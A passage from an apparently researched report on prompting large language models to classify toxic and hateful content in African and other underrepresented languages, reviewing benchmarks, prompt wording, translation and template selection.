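The models' scores are low in English as well as in African languages, so they aren't good evidence that models fail to understand harm in African languages in particular. The native-speaker annotators agreed almost perfectly on the categories (0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect). One likely reason for the difference is that the annotators had definitions and examples for every category, while four of the five templates gave the models only the names. The name "Ethical and moral risk" could describe nearly anything on the list, but the annotators' guidelines reserve it for manipulation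 and deception that may not be illegal.

The harmless requests are also assigned harm categories. The question about how to register a charity in Goma is labelled "Criminal Activity & Exploitation" because it shares a scenario with the phishing request, although a correct reading of the question gives no good reason to choose that label. If the main results count such items, as the fine-tuning results do, scores in the fifties probably understate how well the models identify kinds of harm in unsafe requests. A moderation team that wants categories would do better to define each one in the prompt and apply them only to texts already labelled toxic.

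### Does a larger model help?

Within a model family, a larger model usually does better in English, but the gain may not carry over to languages with little pretraining data. The readiness report includes a comparison on AfroBench-Lite, which covers seven tasks in 14 African languages. None of the tasks is about toxicity.

| Model | English average | African average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0 | 39.6 |
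| Gemma 2 27B | 80.6 | 43.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5 | 52.6 |

Tripling the size of Gemma 2 added 10.6 points in English and 3.9 in African languages. Moving to the next generation at the same size added nothing in English and 9.1 points in African languages. Google changed many things between the two generations, so the cause of the gain is unclear, but in this comparison release date was a better guide than parameter count to performance in African languages. Adapting a model to African languages does not guarantee good results either. Lugha-Llama 8B, which was adapted this way, averaged 21.0 in African languages. It scored only 31.3 in English, so it probably had trouble with the task format as well as the languages.

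The usual citation for hate speech is Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro's (2025) workshop paper on Ethiopian languages, *Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech*. They collected TikTok and YouTube comments in Oromo, Amharic, Tigrinya and English, and tested models on 1,000 comments per language, half of them hateful. Each prompt had English instructions and six labelled examples in the language of the comments. They conclude that increasing model size alone does not make a model robust across languages, and that larger models often do worse. The table shows results for four of the models, with the last column calculated from the precision and recall in the paper.

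| Model | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Amharic | Hateful Amharic comments flagged | Acceptable Amharic comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67.5% | 51.4% | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.0% | 49.0% | 74% | 76% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 50.2% | 3% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 50.4% | 21% | 21% |

In Amharic, all of these models flagged acceptable comments about as often as hateful ones, so their labels carried almost no information. Mistral 7B had the best F1 in all three Ethiopian languages, but its highest score was 67.3, and flagging every comment would give 66.7. Llama 3's F1 in Amharic fell from 59.2 for the small version to 6.4 for the large one because the small version mostly answered "hate" and the large one almost always answered "no hate". Neither version could distinguish hateful comments from ordinary ones, so the results support the claim that size did not help,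 but they don't show that it hurt.

There are other reasons to read this study cautiously. Ibrahim and colleagues had to compress the larger models by storing their parameters at lower precision, which they think hurt performance in the Ethiopian languages, so the study can't separate the effect of size from that of compression. The published results also contain duplicate rows, with identical scores for DeepSeek 7B and a mid-sized Llama model in Tigrinya and in English. Even on comments that mixed English with an Ethiopian language, no model classified more than 58.6% correctly. Perhaps the comments were hard to classify because a model or a person would need the video to understand them.

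Azime and colleagues tested much newer models, several of which did well on a test that includes Amharic and Oromo. Only running the new models on the old comments would show how much of the difference comes from better models and how much from easier texts. Ibrahim and colleagues could not release those comments because of the platforms' terms of use.

### Does the amount of text predict accuracy?

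If the size of a language's corpus predicted accuracy, one could skip some of the testing. The strong correlation reported earlier for African languages was for classifying texts by topic. There is less evidence for harmful content, but it also suggests that accuracy rises with corpus size.

Yang and colleagues translated three English safety datasets into eight languages and grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl. The low-resource group was Bengali and Swahili. The table shows the F1 of Aegis-Defensive on each dataset.

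| Dataset | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 85.0 | 82.6 | 77.9 | 66.7 |
| Moderation | 69.3 | 63.9 | 61.0 | 52.2 |
| ToxicChat | 63.8 | 53.7 | 45.0 | 23.1 |

The decline is consistent, but the evidence covers only one guard model from 2024 and two low-resource languages. The translations came straight from Google Translate, so translation errors may explain some of the decline.

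The Ethiopian study doesn't help answer this question because the models were close to chance in both Amharic and Oromo, even though Amharic has almost six times as much text in MADLAD-400.

AfriGuard covers a far wider range of corpus sizes, from Wolof to Swahili, but it is still a weak test of whether corpus size matters. With ten languages, a rank correlation would have to exceed about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Native speakers also rated only 85% of the Wolof scenarios as plausible, compared with about 99% or more for every other language. Machine translation is probably worse into Wolof than into Swahili too, which leaves reviewers more to fix. A low score in Wolof could therefore come from the model's lack of Wolof text or from flaws in the test items. Because the scenarios differ by country, the fairest comparison is how much each language's score drops from English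 on the same requests, though translation can still affect the drop.

AfriGuard establishes that corpus size alone does not determine how well a model performs. All the developers face the same shortage of African text on the web, yet their models' scores on the same requests range from chance to over 90. Developers can collect more text, as AfriqueQwen's developers did, or train more effectively on the text that exists.

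Choosing a model by its average score is still risky, because an average of 90.6 over ten languages could mean 95 in nine of them and 51 in the other. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks and found that combined scores often conceal such differences. AfriGuard publishes separate scores for each language, so somebody building a classifier for Twi should compare models by their Twi scores. A single score near 90% on 1,000 requests has a margin of error of about two points either way, so a one-point lead is no reason to pay more for a model.

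### Why real posts are probably harder

AfriGuard's items are easier to classify as safe or unsafe than most content a moderator sees. Grok was asked for "benign" requests and "highly dangerous or illegal" ones, so the set has few borderline cases by design. Native speakers' agreement on the safe/unsafe labels was 0.985, far higher than that of AfriHate's annotators on real tweets. AfriGuard's native speakers judged the English versions, so their agreement is little evidence of how clear the translations are.

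A model may also be able to guess the label without understanding much of the language. The Swahili version of the phishing request keeps the words "crypto" and "Binance" and is several times as long as its safe counterpart. If that pattern is common, a classifier could do fairly well from loanwords and length alone. Scoring a trivial rule, such as "label long requests unsafe", on the same data would be a quick check. Abuse between people offers fewer such clues. For example, "You are a fool" is short and contains no loanwords in most languages.

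Easy items may also conceal differences between languages. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, a 2026 paper, finds that models' internal representations of harm get worse in languages with fewer resources when the safe examples are hard to distinguish from the harmful ones, and that easy safe examples conceal this. The paper did not measure the labels that models give, but it is a good reason to doubt that AfriGuard's gaps would stay small for sarcasm or counter-speech.

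Researchers have begun testing recent models on real comments, though on questions slightly different from toxicity. *GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) contains 9,600 YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, many of which mix English with languages such as Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo. Three annotators from the relevant country decided whether each comment refers to gender and, if so, whether it does so negatively, positively or neutrally. Models did much better on the first question than on the second. A lightly trained classifier matched the strongest prompted models on both questions and beat the smaller and open models on the second. So the choice of model appears to matter most where the judgement is difficult, and a simple yes/no test could overstate how well a cheap model would handle harder judgements. The negative category also differs from toxicity, because it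 includes well-meant stereotypes and excludes general insults.

*No Note Is an Island* (2026) measures toxicity in real comments on crowdsourced fact-checks. GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, reached an F1 of 0.805 on the toxic class, and the small open model Qwen3-4B reached 0.491 before further training. The study is about fact-checking rather than underrepresented languages, so these figures are weak evidence of how well either model would work in Twi or Tigrinya. They do show that even a leading model still makes many errors when classifying toxicity in ordinary comments.

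For now, a sensible shortlist for an African language would include a strong closed model and, if one exists, an open model adapted to that language. A guard model is worth adding only if its developer tested it in the language. Even a large commercial service may not cover the language. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm*, a 2026 study of hate speech in Urdu, had to leave out Google's Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer, because it does not support Urdu. Each candidate should then label the same few hundred native posts, with missed harm and over-flagging counted separately. The test should also record how often each model refuses to answer, since some providers' filters block the texts that most need a label.

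## Wording the instructions

Because a zero-shot classifier is given no labelled examples, it depends heavily on the wording of its prompt. Besides the question, a prompt can include definitions of the labels, a fuller policy, a role for the model, the country or culture, the conversation around the text, a request to reason first and an answer format. Researchers have tried all of these, but seldom in underrepresented languages.

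In *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?*, Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025) compared an unusually wide range of prompts, 14 zero-shot and several few-shot, all with English instructions. They tested the prompts on hate speech in Spanish, Portuguese, German, French, Italian, Turkish, Hindi and Arabic. None of these languages is below the 0.1% line. Hindi comes closest, and it counts as underrepresented only by its share of websites. The four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Aya-101 and BloomZ 7B) were small and are now far behind the best. Each language was tested on 1,000 to 2,000 real tweets, and all but Turkish also had cases from HateCheck, the suite of functional tests that SEAHateCheck adapts.

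### The question and the answer format

Ghorbanpour and colleagues publish every prompt's score for Spanish and Portuguese. The table gives the macro F1 of eight zero-shot prompts on real tweets. Two of the prompts differ only in phrasing. One is the question "Is the following comment hateful?", and the other is an instruction to classify the comment as hateful or non-hateful. Both require a yes or a no.

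| Prompt | Llama, Spanish | Llama, Portuguese | Qwen, Spanish | Qwen, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 40.1 | 45.0 | 62.3 | 42.7 |
| Instruction to classify | 63.1 | 67.1 | 62.6 | 70.6 |
| Definition of hate speech | 62.2 | 45.8 | 42.4 | 66.0 |
| Definition and cultural cue | 57.5 | 63.3 | 42.4 | 69.5 |
| Definitions of related terms | 62.8 | 69.8 | 63.4 | 59.8 |
| Moderator role | 59.0 | 70.8 | 43.8 | 41.6 |
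| Moderator role and steps | 55.4 | 67.1 | 59.9 | 73.4 |
| Entailment | 47.7 | 49.5 | 18.5 | 8.5 |

Rephrasing the question seems to raise Llama's Spanish score by 23 points and do nothing for Qwen's, but much of this difference is probably a scoring artifact. With a definition and one, three or five labelled examples per class in the prompt, Qwen scored 71.7, 71.4 and 47.6 in Portuguese. The last score is two-thirds of the one before it, and the same drop appears in several other places in the results. This would happen if even one answer among the 2,000 tweets was neither yes nor no and the scoring program counted it as a third class. No tweet belongs to that class, so its F1 would be zero, and macro F1 would be an average of three numbers instead of two: (2 × 71.4 + 0) / 3 = 47.6.

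If this explanation is right, Qwen's Spanish scores of 42 to 44 correspond to about 64 to 66, and 13 of its 14 Spanish prompts score between 60 and 66. The exception is the entailment prompt, which presents the tweet as a premise and asks whether it follows that the tweet contains hate speech. In Portuguese, this prompt scored 8.5, well below the 24 that answering "yes" to everything would have scored, so Qwen must often have returned output the program couldn't read.

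Anyone who tests prompts should count unreadable answers separately and decide in advance how to score them. One AfriHate template defines a label "ABUSE" but then asks for "ABUSIVE", so the program that reads the answers has to accept both. A search for "SAFE" will also match "UNSAFE". Models may also choose the first option more often, so Ghorbanpour and colleagues randomized the order of "yes" and "no".

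### The best prompt in each language

The table shows which zero-shot prompt did best on real tweets for the two stronger models.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Classify, 63.1 | Translate first, 64.8 |
| Portuguese | Role, 70.8 | Role and steps, 73.4 |
| Hindi | Steps, 52.1 | Related terms, 53.8 |
| Arabic | Classify, 62.7 | Entailment, 70.6 |
| French | Steps, 55.2 | Entailment, 55.6 |
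| Italian | Related terms, 75.9 | Cultural cue, 73.3 |
| German | Role, 50.2 | Name the target, 50.2 |
| Turkish | Classify, 76.2 | Translate first, 75.9 |

Ghorbanpour and colleagues conclude that each language often needs its own prompt. The evidence is weaker than the variety of top-scoring prompts suggests. Llama's three best prompts in Spanish score within a point of each other, a gap that chance could easily produce with 2,000 tweets. Each language also has its own dataset, so a prompt may suit the dataset rather than the language. The Spanish tweets are about immigrants and women, while the German set is adversarial, meaning people built it to be hard for classifiers. The German scores near 50 also seem to reflect the scoring problem described earlier, since both models reach 75 or more once the prompt includes examples.

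A prompt that works in one language can fail in another. The entailment prompt gave Qwen its best result in Arabic and its worst in Portuguese. A team that has tuned a prompt on English or French posts still has to test it on Hausa ones.

### Definitions and policies

Including a definition in the prompt lets the builder specify what counts as hate speech rather than leave it to the model. Definitions made little difference in the comparisons that seem unaffected by the scoring problem. Llama scored 62.2 in Spanish with a definition and 63.1 with the instruction to classify. Aya-101 scored about a point higher in Spanish with a definition than with the plain question, and less than half a point higher in Portuguese. The definition was a standard one, an expression of hostility towards people because of their race, religion, gender and so on, so it probably added little to what the models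 had already learned.

Definitions should matter more when a policy differs from common usage. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested such a case with 300 English posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the communities concerned had labelled each use as derogatory or as reclaimed, meaning used with pride or affection. A longer prompt that defined both terms raised F1 by 0.11 to 0.27 for four systems, including GPT-4o and Gemma 2, but lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. The models' explanations changed more uniformly, adopting words from the definitions, often for both labels. "Reclamatory", which occurred only in the longer prompt, became the most characteristic word in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory.

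Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change how models justify a decision more than how they make it. That seems too strong given gains of up to 0.27, and the experiment can't isolate the effect of the definitions because the longer prompt also changed the model's role from moderation assistant to expert in sociolinguistics. It also told the model to assume that the writer belonged to the community. The annotators had made the same assumption, so this instruction alone could explain much of the improvement.

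The definition in a prompt can also contradict the dataset's labels. Of the five templates in AfriHate, only the first names political affiliation as a ground for hate. The other four list race, religion, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation, followed by "other characteristics". The annotators counted political attacks as hate, so a model that follows one of these four templates closely could label such attacks as abuse and lose points, especially in Tigrinya. AfriHate doesn't report separate scores for the four, so readers can't tell how much this affected the results.

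The longest AfriGuard template condenses the annotators' guidelines into the prompt, which is the best way to avoid such mismatches. However, it lists English phrases such as "without getting caught" as signs of an unsafe request, but the requests are in languages such as Twi and Wolof. A model would have to recognise the equivalent phrase in a language that barely appears in its pretraining data. Native speakers could easily add the equivalent phrases to the prompt. For a moderation policy, they could also add local insults and borderline cases on which annotators disagreed, as long as those cases come from the development split.

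Only some systems can take a policy this way. Chance and Chang added a sentence about reclaimed slurs to ShieldGemma's policy, and its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, mainly because it flagged less text overall, including fewer derogatory uses of slurs. They had no comparable way to change the policy for Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard.

### Roles and cultural cues

Many prompts begin by telling the model that it is a content moderator or a safety expert, in the hope that it will judge text as such a person would. Compared with the instruction to classify, the moderator role lowered Llama's score by four points in Spanish and raised it by four in Portuguese. The role prompt also changed the question from whether the text is hateful to whether it violates "the community's hate speech policy", which it did not define. A role is easy to try, but there is no good reason to expect it to help much.

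Cultural cues have a better rationale, because the same word can be friendly in one place and insulting in another. Ghorbanpour and colleagues cite earlier work in which naming a place brought models' labels closer to those of local people. Their own cue was an instruction to consider the idioms and norms of communities that speak the language. Adding it to the definition raised Qwen's score by 3.5 points in Portuguese, but lowered Llama's by 5 points in Spanish and Aya's by 3 in Spanish and 11 in Portuguese.

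A cue can only draw on what the model learned in training, which for Twi may be very little. It may also be too vague. Telling a model that a post comes from Nigeria won't settle whether *aboki* is an insult, because that depends on the region. One AfriGuard template names the country but also includes an instruction to judge "independently of local linguistic variation or phrasing". That may be sensible for dangerous requests, but it would be a mistake for insults.

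### The conversation around the comment

Specific facts about what a comment responds to seem to help more than general reminders about culture. Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic (*Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages*, 2025) collected 4,500 YouTube and TikTok comments, 1,500 each in Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian. They labelled every comment themselves, with an agreement of 0.87, and found 2,300 toxic. They ran four models, all since superseded, with and without a short description of the video being commented on.

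| Model | Video described? | Toxic, caught | Toxic, missed | Acceptable, flagged | Acceptable, passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | 1,489 | 811 | 332 | 1,868 | 0.723 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | 1,820 | 480 | 467 | 1,733 | 0.794 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 1,338 | 962 | 86 | 2,114 | 0.719 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 1,592 | 708 | 105 | 2,095 | 0.797 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 1,388 | 912 | 199 | 2,001 | 0.714 |
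| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 1,806 | 494 | 303 | 1,897 | 0.819 |
| Claude 3 Opus | No | 1,188 | 1,112 | 83 | 2,117 | 0.665 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Yes | 1,440 | 860 | 165 | 2,035 | 0.738 |

The paper reports an average gain in recall of about 0.12, though its counts give 0.14. F1 rose by 0.07 to 0.10, with gains for every model in each of the three languages. The longer prompts cost 27% to 34% more. All four models also wrongly flagged more harmless comments, but the increase varied widely. GPT-4.1 caught 254 more toxic comments and raised 19 more false alarms, while GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 331 more and raised 135 more false alarms. False alarms would matter more on a platform where most comments are harmless.

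Without a description of the video, all four models labelled the comment "Why did they elect a sick person?" non-toxic, even though both versions of the prompt included an instruction to consider slang, sarcasm and cultural context. They labelled it toxic once the prompt included a description of the video as a Serbian politician struggling in an interview. Descriptions can also mislead the models. Under a football video, someone joked that a player deserved veteran status for a foul that stopped an attack, and two models labelled the joke toxic when given the description. A description can also leave out what commenters discuss. Several comments on a video of a man throwing money in the street were about his hair, which wasn't in the description, and the models misclassified some of them.

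The gain may be smaller in practice. Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic wrote the descriptions by hand, and they had watched the videos before they labelled the comments, so the labels rest partly on knowledge that the models lacked without a description. The 4,500 comments came from only 15 videos, so they are not fully independent. The study also didn't include an irrelevant description as a control, which would have shown whether a longer prompt by itself makes models flag more comments. GPT-4.1's false alarms increased very little, which suggests that prompt length didn't have this effect, at least for that model.

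These languages are also a poor stand-in for Twi. Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian are so similar that a model can apply what it has learned from one to the others, and Croatian is above the 0.1% line. An English description of the video can't help a model that doesn't understand a Twi comment, even though it would be just as easy to supply. A moderation system would have to generate the context automatically. The post's title and the parent comment are the obvious things to try first.

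### Reasoning before the answer

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. This can change the answer because the model predicts each token from all the text before it, including its own reasoning. An explanation written after the label can't affect the label. The basic prompt that Chance and Chang used asks for the label first, so the explanations that follow aren't evidence of how the model reached its decision. Moderators who see such an explanation next to a flag shouldn't assume it shows why the model flagged the content.

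Ghorbanpour and colleagues call several of their prompts chain-of-thought, but the models wrote no reasoning. The prompts list steps, such as identifying the target and assessing the hostility, then tell the model to answer only yes or no. The program also cut off answers after ten tokens. These prompts therefore test the effect of a checklist. Adding the checklist to the moderator role lowered Llama's score by about 3.6 points in both Spanish and Portuguese, but the combination was Qwen's best prompt in Portuguese. The "translate first" prompts likewise leave no room to write a translation.

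There is hardly any evidence on whether written reasoning helps in underrepresented languages. One AfriHate template requires an explanation before the label, but its score is reported only as part of an average. Azime and colleagues switched reasoning off wherever they could, and the Balkan study capped answers at ten tokens. Ghorbanpour and colleagues cite a study in which chain-of-thought prompts improved hate speech detection, mainly in English. Many current models can reason before they answer, so a builder can compare results from the same prompt with reasoning on and off. Reasoning seems most likely to help with sarcasm and counter-speech, where the obvious reading is wrong. It is unlikely to help when the model hasn't learned what a key word means.

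### Why harmless changes move scores

Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a model's scores to change when a prompt's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel et al., 2026) reviews earlier studies in which a different separator, extra spaces or different capitalization changed a model's accuracy, and sometimes changed which model ranked first.

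Some researchers argue that much of a model's sensitivity to small changes in a prompt comes from underspecified prompts, which don't state the task or the possible answers. Suppose a prompt contains only a comment and the word "Label:". The model could continue in many ways, so it might give TOXIC a probability of 0.004 and ACCEPTABLE 0.003. A program that compares the two will answer TOXIC, but the difference is so small that adding a comma to the prompt could reverse it. Stating the task and the labels moves most of the probability onto the label words, so small changes matter less.

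Pecher and colleagues compared ten minimal wordings of instructions with ten full ones, using ten small models on English tasks that did not include toxicity. For multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20 to 30% across the minimal wordings and by only 2 to 3% across the full ones. For text classification, full instructions usually helped, but on one set of news articles every model did worse with them than with minimal ones. Adding two labelled examples per class was the most consistent remedy, especially in models trained to follow instructions.

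Underspecification can't be the whole explanation. Ghorbanpour and colleagues' prompts all state the task and the allowed answers, yet Qwen's results in Portuguese still range from 57.5 to 73.4 across them, even without the scores that look like artefacts.

AfriHate and AfriGuard, the two largest collections for African languages, each used five templates but report scores averaged across them, so they don't show how results vary by template. Two of the AfriHate templates contain the same definitions and question and differ mainly in whether the tweet comes before or after the definitions. Separate scores for these two would have shown the effect of order. AfriHate does have one table of GPT-4o results with a single template, but these can't safely be compared with the averages because the paper seems to have swapped GPT-4o's F1 and accuracy figures.

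Results could well be more sensitive to wording in these languages, because when a model barely understands a text, the wording of the instructions may determine which label it chooses. But a model can also give the same label regardless of the wording. In AfriHate, Mistral 7B without examples averaged an accuracy of 14.3% in Twi, where at least 100 of the 698 test tweets (14.3%) are hateful, and 55% in Tigrinya, where 58% of all the tweets are hateful. Both figures suggest that it answered "hate" almost every time, whatever the template. Similar results across templates therefore don't prove that a classifier works.

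Pecher and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to the label words correlated with its accuracy (by as much as 0.757). This may be useful where labels are scarce, because anyone with access to token probabilities can measure it on unlabelled posts and discard templates that leave most of the probability on other words. It is only a first filter, because a model can give a high probability to the wrong label.

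### Choosing a template

A careful choice takes five steps.

1. Write at least five templates that express the same policy but differ in wording, order and answer format. To test an optional part, such as a role, write pairs that differ only in that part.
2. Run all of them on the development split, and count missed harm, over-flagging and unreadable answers separately.
3. Choose one template, and stop changing it.
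4. Run every template on the test split. Report the score of the chosen one, along with the mean, the worst score and the range of the whole set.
5. Repeat the comparison whenever the model changes, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit the next.

The invented example below shows how much choosing a template on the test split can inflate its score. Four of the templates are about equally good and one is bad. The last column shows how each would do on a large number of new posts.

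| Template | Development F1 | Test F1 | F1 on new posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 68 | 70 |
| B | 74 | 70 | 71 |
| C | 68 | 74 | 70 |
| D | 70 | 69 | 70 |
| E | 57 | 59 | 58 |

If the template is chosen by its score on the test split, the choice is C and the reported score is 74, but C gets only 70 on new posts. Choosing on the development split selects B, whose test score of 70 is close to the 71 it gets on new posts. B's development score of 74 was just as lucky as C's test score, but it is used only to choose the template and not reported as the result. A full report would give the chosen template's score of 70, along with the five templates' average of 68, lowest score of 59 and range of 15 points.

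The inflation grows with the number of templates. Suppose 14 templates are equally good and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be, on average, about 1.7 standard deviations, or 3.4 points, too high. When templates label the same texts, their random errors are positively correlated, so the real inflation is usually smaller.

Small differences between templates on the development split are seldom worth acting on. A simple check is to look only at the texts on which two templates disagree. If there are 40 of these and one template is right on 25, that is weak evidence that it is better, because two equally good templates would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven. In that case, it makes more sense to choose the shorter template or the one that produces fewer unreadable answers.

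The mean and range of scores across templates matter most when comparing models, since one model can look better than another merely because the template suits it. For a classifier in use, the chosen template's score matters most, though a wide range suggests that a later edit to the prompt could lower that score.

### How prompting compared with trained classifiers

Ghorbanpour and colleagues also trained two multilingual encoders, XLM-T and mDeBERTa, on the labelled tweets they had not set aside for testing. The table compares the better encoder with the best prompted result, whether or not the prompt included examples.

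| Language | Tweets: encoder | Tweets: prompted | HateCheck: encoder | HateCheck: prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 82.8 | 68.9 | 67.9 | 87.4 |
| Portuguese | 73.2 | 73.7 | 58.9 | 86.6 |
| Hindi | 59.2 | 54.9 | 24.9 | 66.0 |
| Arabic | 70.3 | 70.6 | 25.5 | 71.9 |
| French | 51.6 | 55.6 | 26.6 | 84.6 |
| Italian | 79.7 | 76.6 | 54.1 | 84.2 |
| German | 80.4 | 77.6 | 74.4 | 89.7 |
| Turkish | 92.7 | 81.8 | – | – |

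On real tweets, the encoders scored higher than prompting in five languages, by 14 points in Spanish. They did so even though the comparison favours prompting: each prompting score is the highest that dozens of combinations of model and prompt achieved on the test tweets, while each encoder score is an average over five training runs. Prompting's narrow wins in Portuguese and Arabic are therefore weak evidence that it works better there. Neither method worked well in French or Hindi. Because only about one tweet in nine is hateful in the French data and one in eight in the Hindi data, labelling every tweet as acceptable would score about 47 in both.

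On HateCheck, prompting beat the encoders in every language, by 15 to 58 points. Ghorbanpour and colleagues see this as a sign that large models generalise better. That probably explains part of the gap, but the encoders did worst in Hindi, Arabic and French, the three languages whose training tweets contained the least hate. About 70% of HateCheck's cases are hateful, so a classifier that never flags anything would score about 23, close to what the encoders scored in these languages. Training on so little hate had apparently led them to flag almost nothing. Lowering the threshold for flagging might have narrowed the gap.

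The encoder XLM-T needed 100 to 200 labelled examples to match prompting on real tweets in Spanish, 300 to 400 in Hindi and 600 to 700 in German. In Portuguese, Arabic, French and Italian, prompting still matched or beat XLM-T trained on 2,000 examples.

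## Choosing the language of the instructions and of the text

Ghorbanpour and colleagues tested only English prompts, whatever language the tweets were in. This is usual, but someone building a classifier for Hausa can choose from at least four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Instructions | Text that the model labels |
|---|---|---|
| English instructions | English | Original |
| All in the target language | Hausa | Original |
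| Separate translation | English | English version from another system |
| Self-translation | English | English version from the same model |

One reason to write the instructions in English is that models have had by far the most practice following English instructions. For a post in Hausa, writing the instructions in Hausa keeps the definitions, the sample insults and the post in one language, and local moderators can check them. A third option is to translate the post into English before labelling it, because models and trained classifiers are strongest in English. The label words can stay in English in all three cases, which makes the answers easier for a program to read. In *Better to Ask in English*, Dey, Tarannum and colleagues (2024) kept the label words in English when their prompts were in Bangla, Hindi and Urdu.

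Prompting entirely in the target language used to fail outright. In *Evaluation of large language models using an Indian language LGBTI+ lexicon* (2023), two of the models returned nothing when prompted in Indian languages, so the researchers mixed in English. Current models seldom fail so visibly, which makes it harder to tell which combination of languages works best.

### Where meaning gets lost

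A translation system usually needs the source language to be specified. In *Translate, then Detect*, Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) named the source language when they prompted general-purpose models to translate posts. A platform would need an automatic language detector to supply that name, and no single name is correct for a post that is half Hausa and half English. Putting the original post in the classification prompt, rather than a translation, avoids this step.

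Translation can hide abuse, most obviously when the abuse relies on slurs or slang. *Is Hate Lost in Translation?* (Chan, Nguyen and Joshi, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now long superseded, by having it translate posts into English and then label them for hatred of LGBTQIA+ people. The model translated an Italian slur for gay men as "rich man" because the slur resembles *ricco*, the word for rich. In comments that mixed Tamil with English, it changed the number 9, an insulting code for transgender people, to "9 out of 10", and a threat to hit someone with a slipper to a remark about a person called Serpala. It labelled all three translations harmless. Translation can also add abuse. The model translated a blasphemous Italian oath that expresses only anger word for word, which produced sexual insults, and then flagged it.

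English may lack the distinction that makes a remark offensive. In *Disability Across Cultures* (2025), disabled people in India judged the question "Why don't you get better glasses?" toxic in formal Hindi but took it for a friend's well-meant question in casual Hindi. Both versions would probably have the same English translation.

Many people also type their language in Latin letters, with no fixed spelling, so one insult can have a dozen forms. This may affect prompted models less than one would expect. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) compared the labels that five models gave to Urdu posts and to their English translations. The labels changed least for posts in Latin letters, including those that mixed Urdu with English. Kara-Isitt and colleagues suggest that such posts share more words and tokens with English. However, consistent labels can still be wrong, because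 a model can miss an insult in both versions. The comparison also used only one dataset of each kind, and the mixed one was originally labelled for emotions, which the researchers converted into toxicity labels.

Keeping the original text does not guarantee that the model will recognise a slur. If a model doesn't know a word, it can neither label it correctly nor translate it. Models did well on slurs in most of the SEAHateCheck tests, but in one breakdown that Ng and colleagues publish, for test cases that had not been translated into English, the 12 models scored between 0 and 0.42 on slurs and between 0.71 and 0.98 on profanity.

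### UbuntuGuard's three conditions

The most direct comparison of English and local-language instructions in African languages is UbuntuGuard, by Abdullahi and colleagues. They built it in four steps:

1. They started from English questions that domain experts had written for a Google project to probe chatbots. The project's 155 experts came from six African countries and included doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders.
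2. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules for each question, saying how a chatbot should respond in that country.
3. Two other models wrote one conversation that followed the policy and one that broke it.
4. Google Translate turned the policies and conversations into the African languages.

UbuntuGuard tests whether a model can apply a policy to a chatbot's replies, and most of its items contain no abuse. Of the 6,210 questions in its breakdown by theme, 470 concern hate speech. One question is whether becoming a pastor in Nigeria is a good career, since pastors are said to be rich. Under the policy, the chatbot must never present the work as a path to quick wealth. In the conversation that breaks this policy, the chatbot is polite throughout but suggests that starting a ministry could be "a lucrative venture".

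Abdullahi and colleagues tested eight guard models and seven general-purpose models in three conditions: everything in English, an English policy with an African-language conversation, and both in the African language. The table gives F1 in each condition. The last column shows how much F1 changed when the policy was in the African language instead of English, calculated from the unrounded scores.

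| Model | All English | English policy, African conversation | All African | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Guard models with a fixed policy* | | | | |
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 | −6.9 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 | +0.4 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 | −2.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 | +11.5 |
| *Guard models that accept a policy* | | | | |
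| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 | +7.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 | −6.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 | −29.5 |
| *General-purpose models* | | | | |
| Qwen-3.1 8B | 98.0 | 68.7 | 71.8 | +3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2 | 77.3 | 69.7 | −7.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.5 | 81.4 | 75.4 | −6.0 |
| Qwen-3.1 32B | 98.6 | 80.9 | 73.3 | −7.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 | −11.1 |
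| gpt-oss-120b | 94.2 | 80.3 | 64.6 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 671B | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 | −2.5 |

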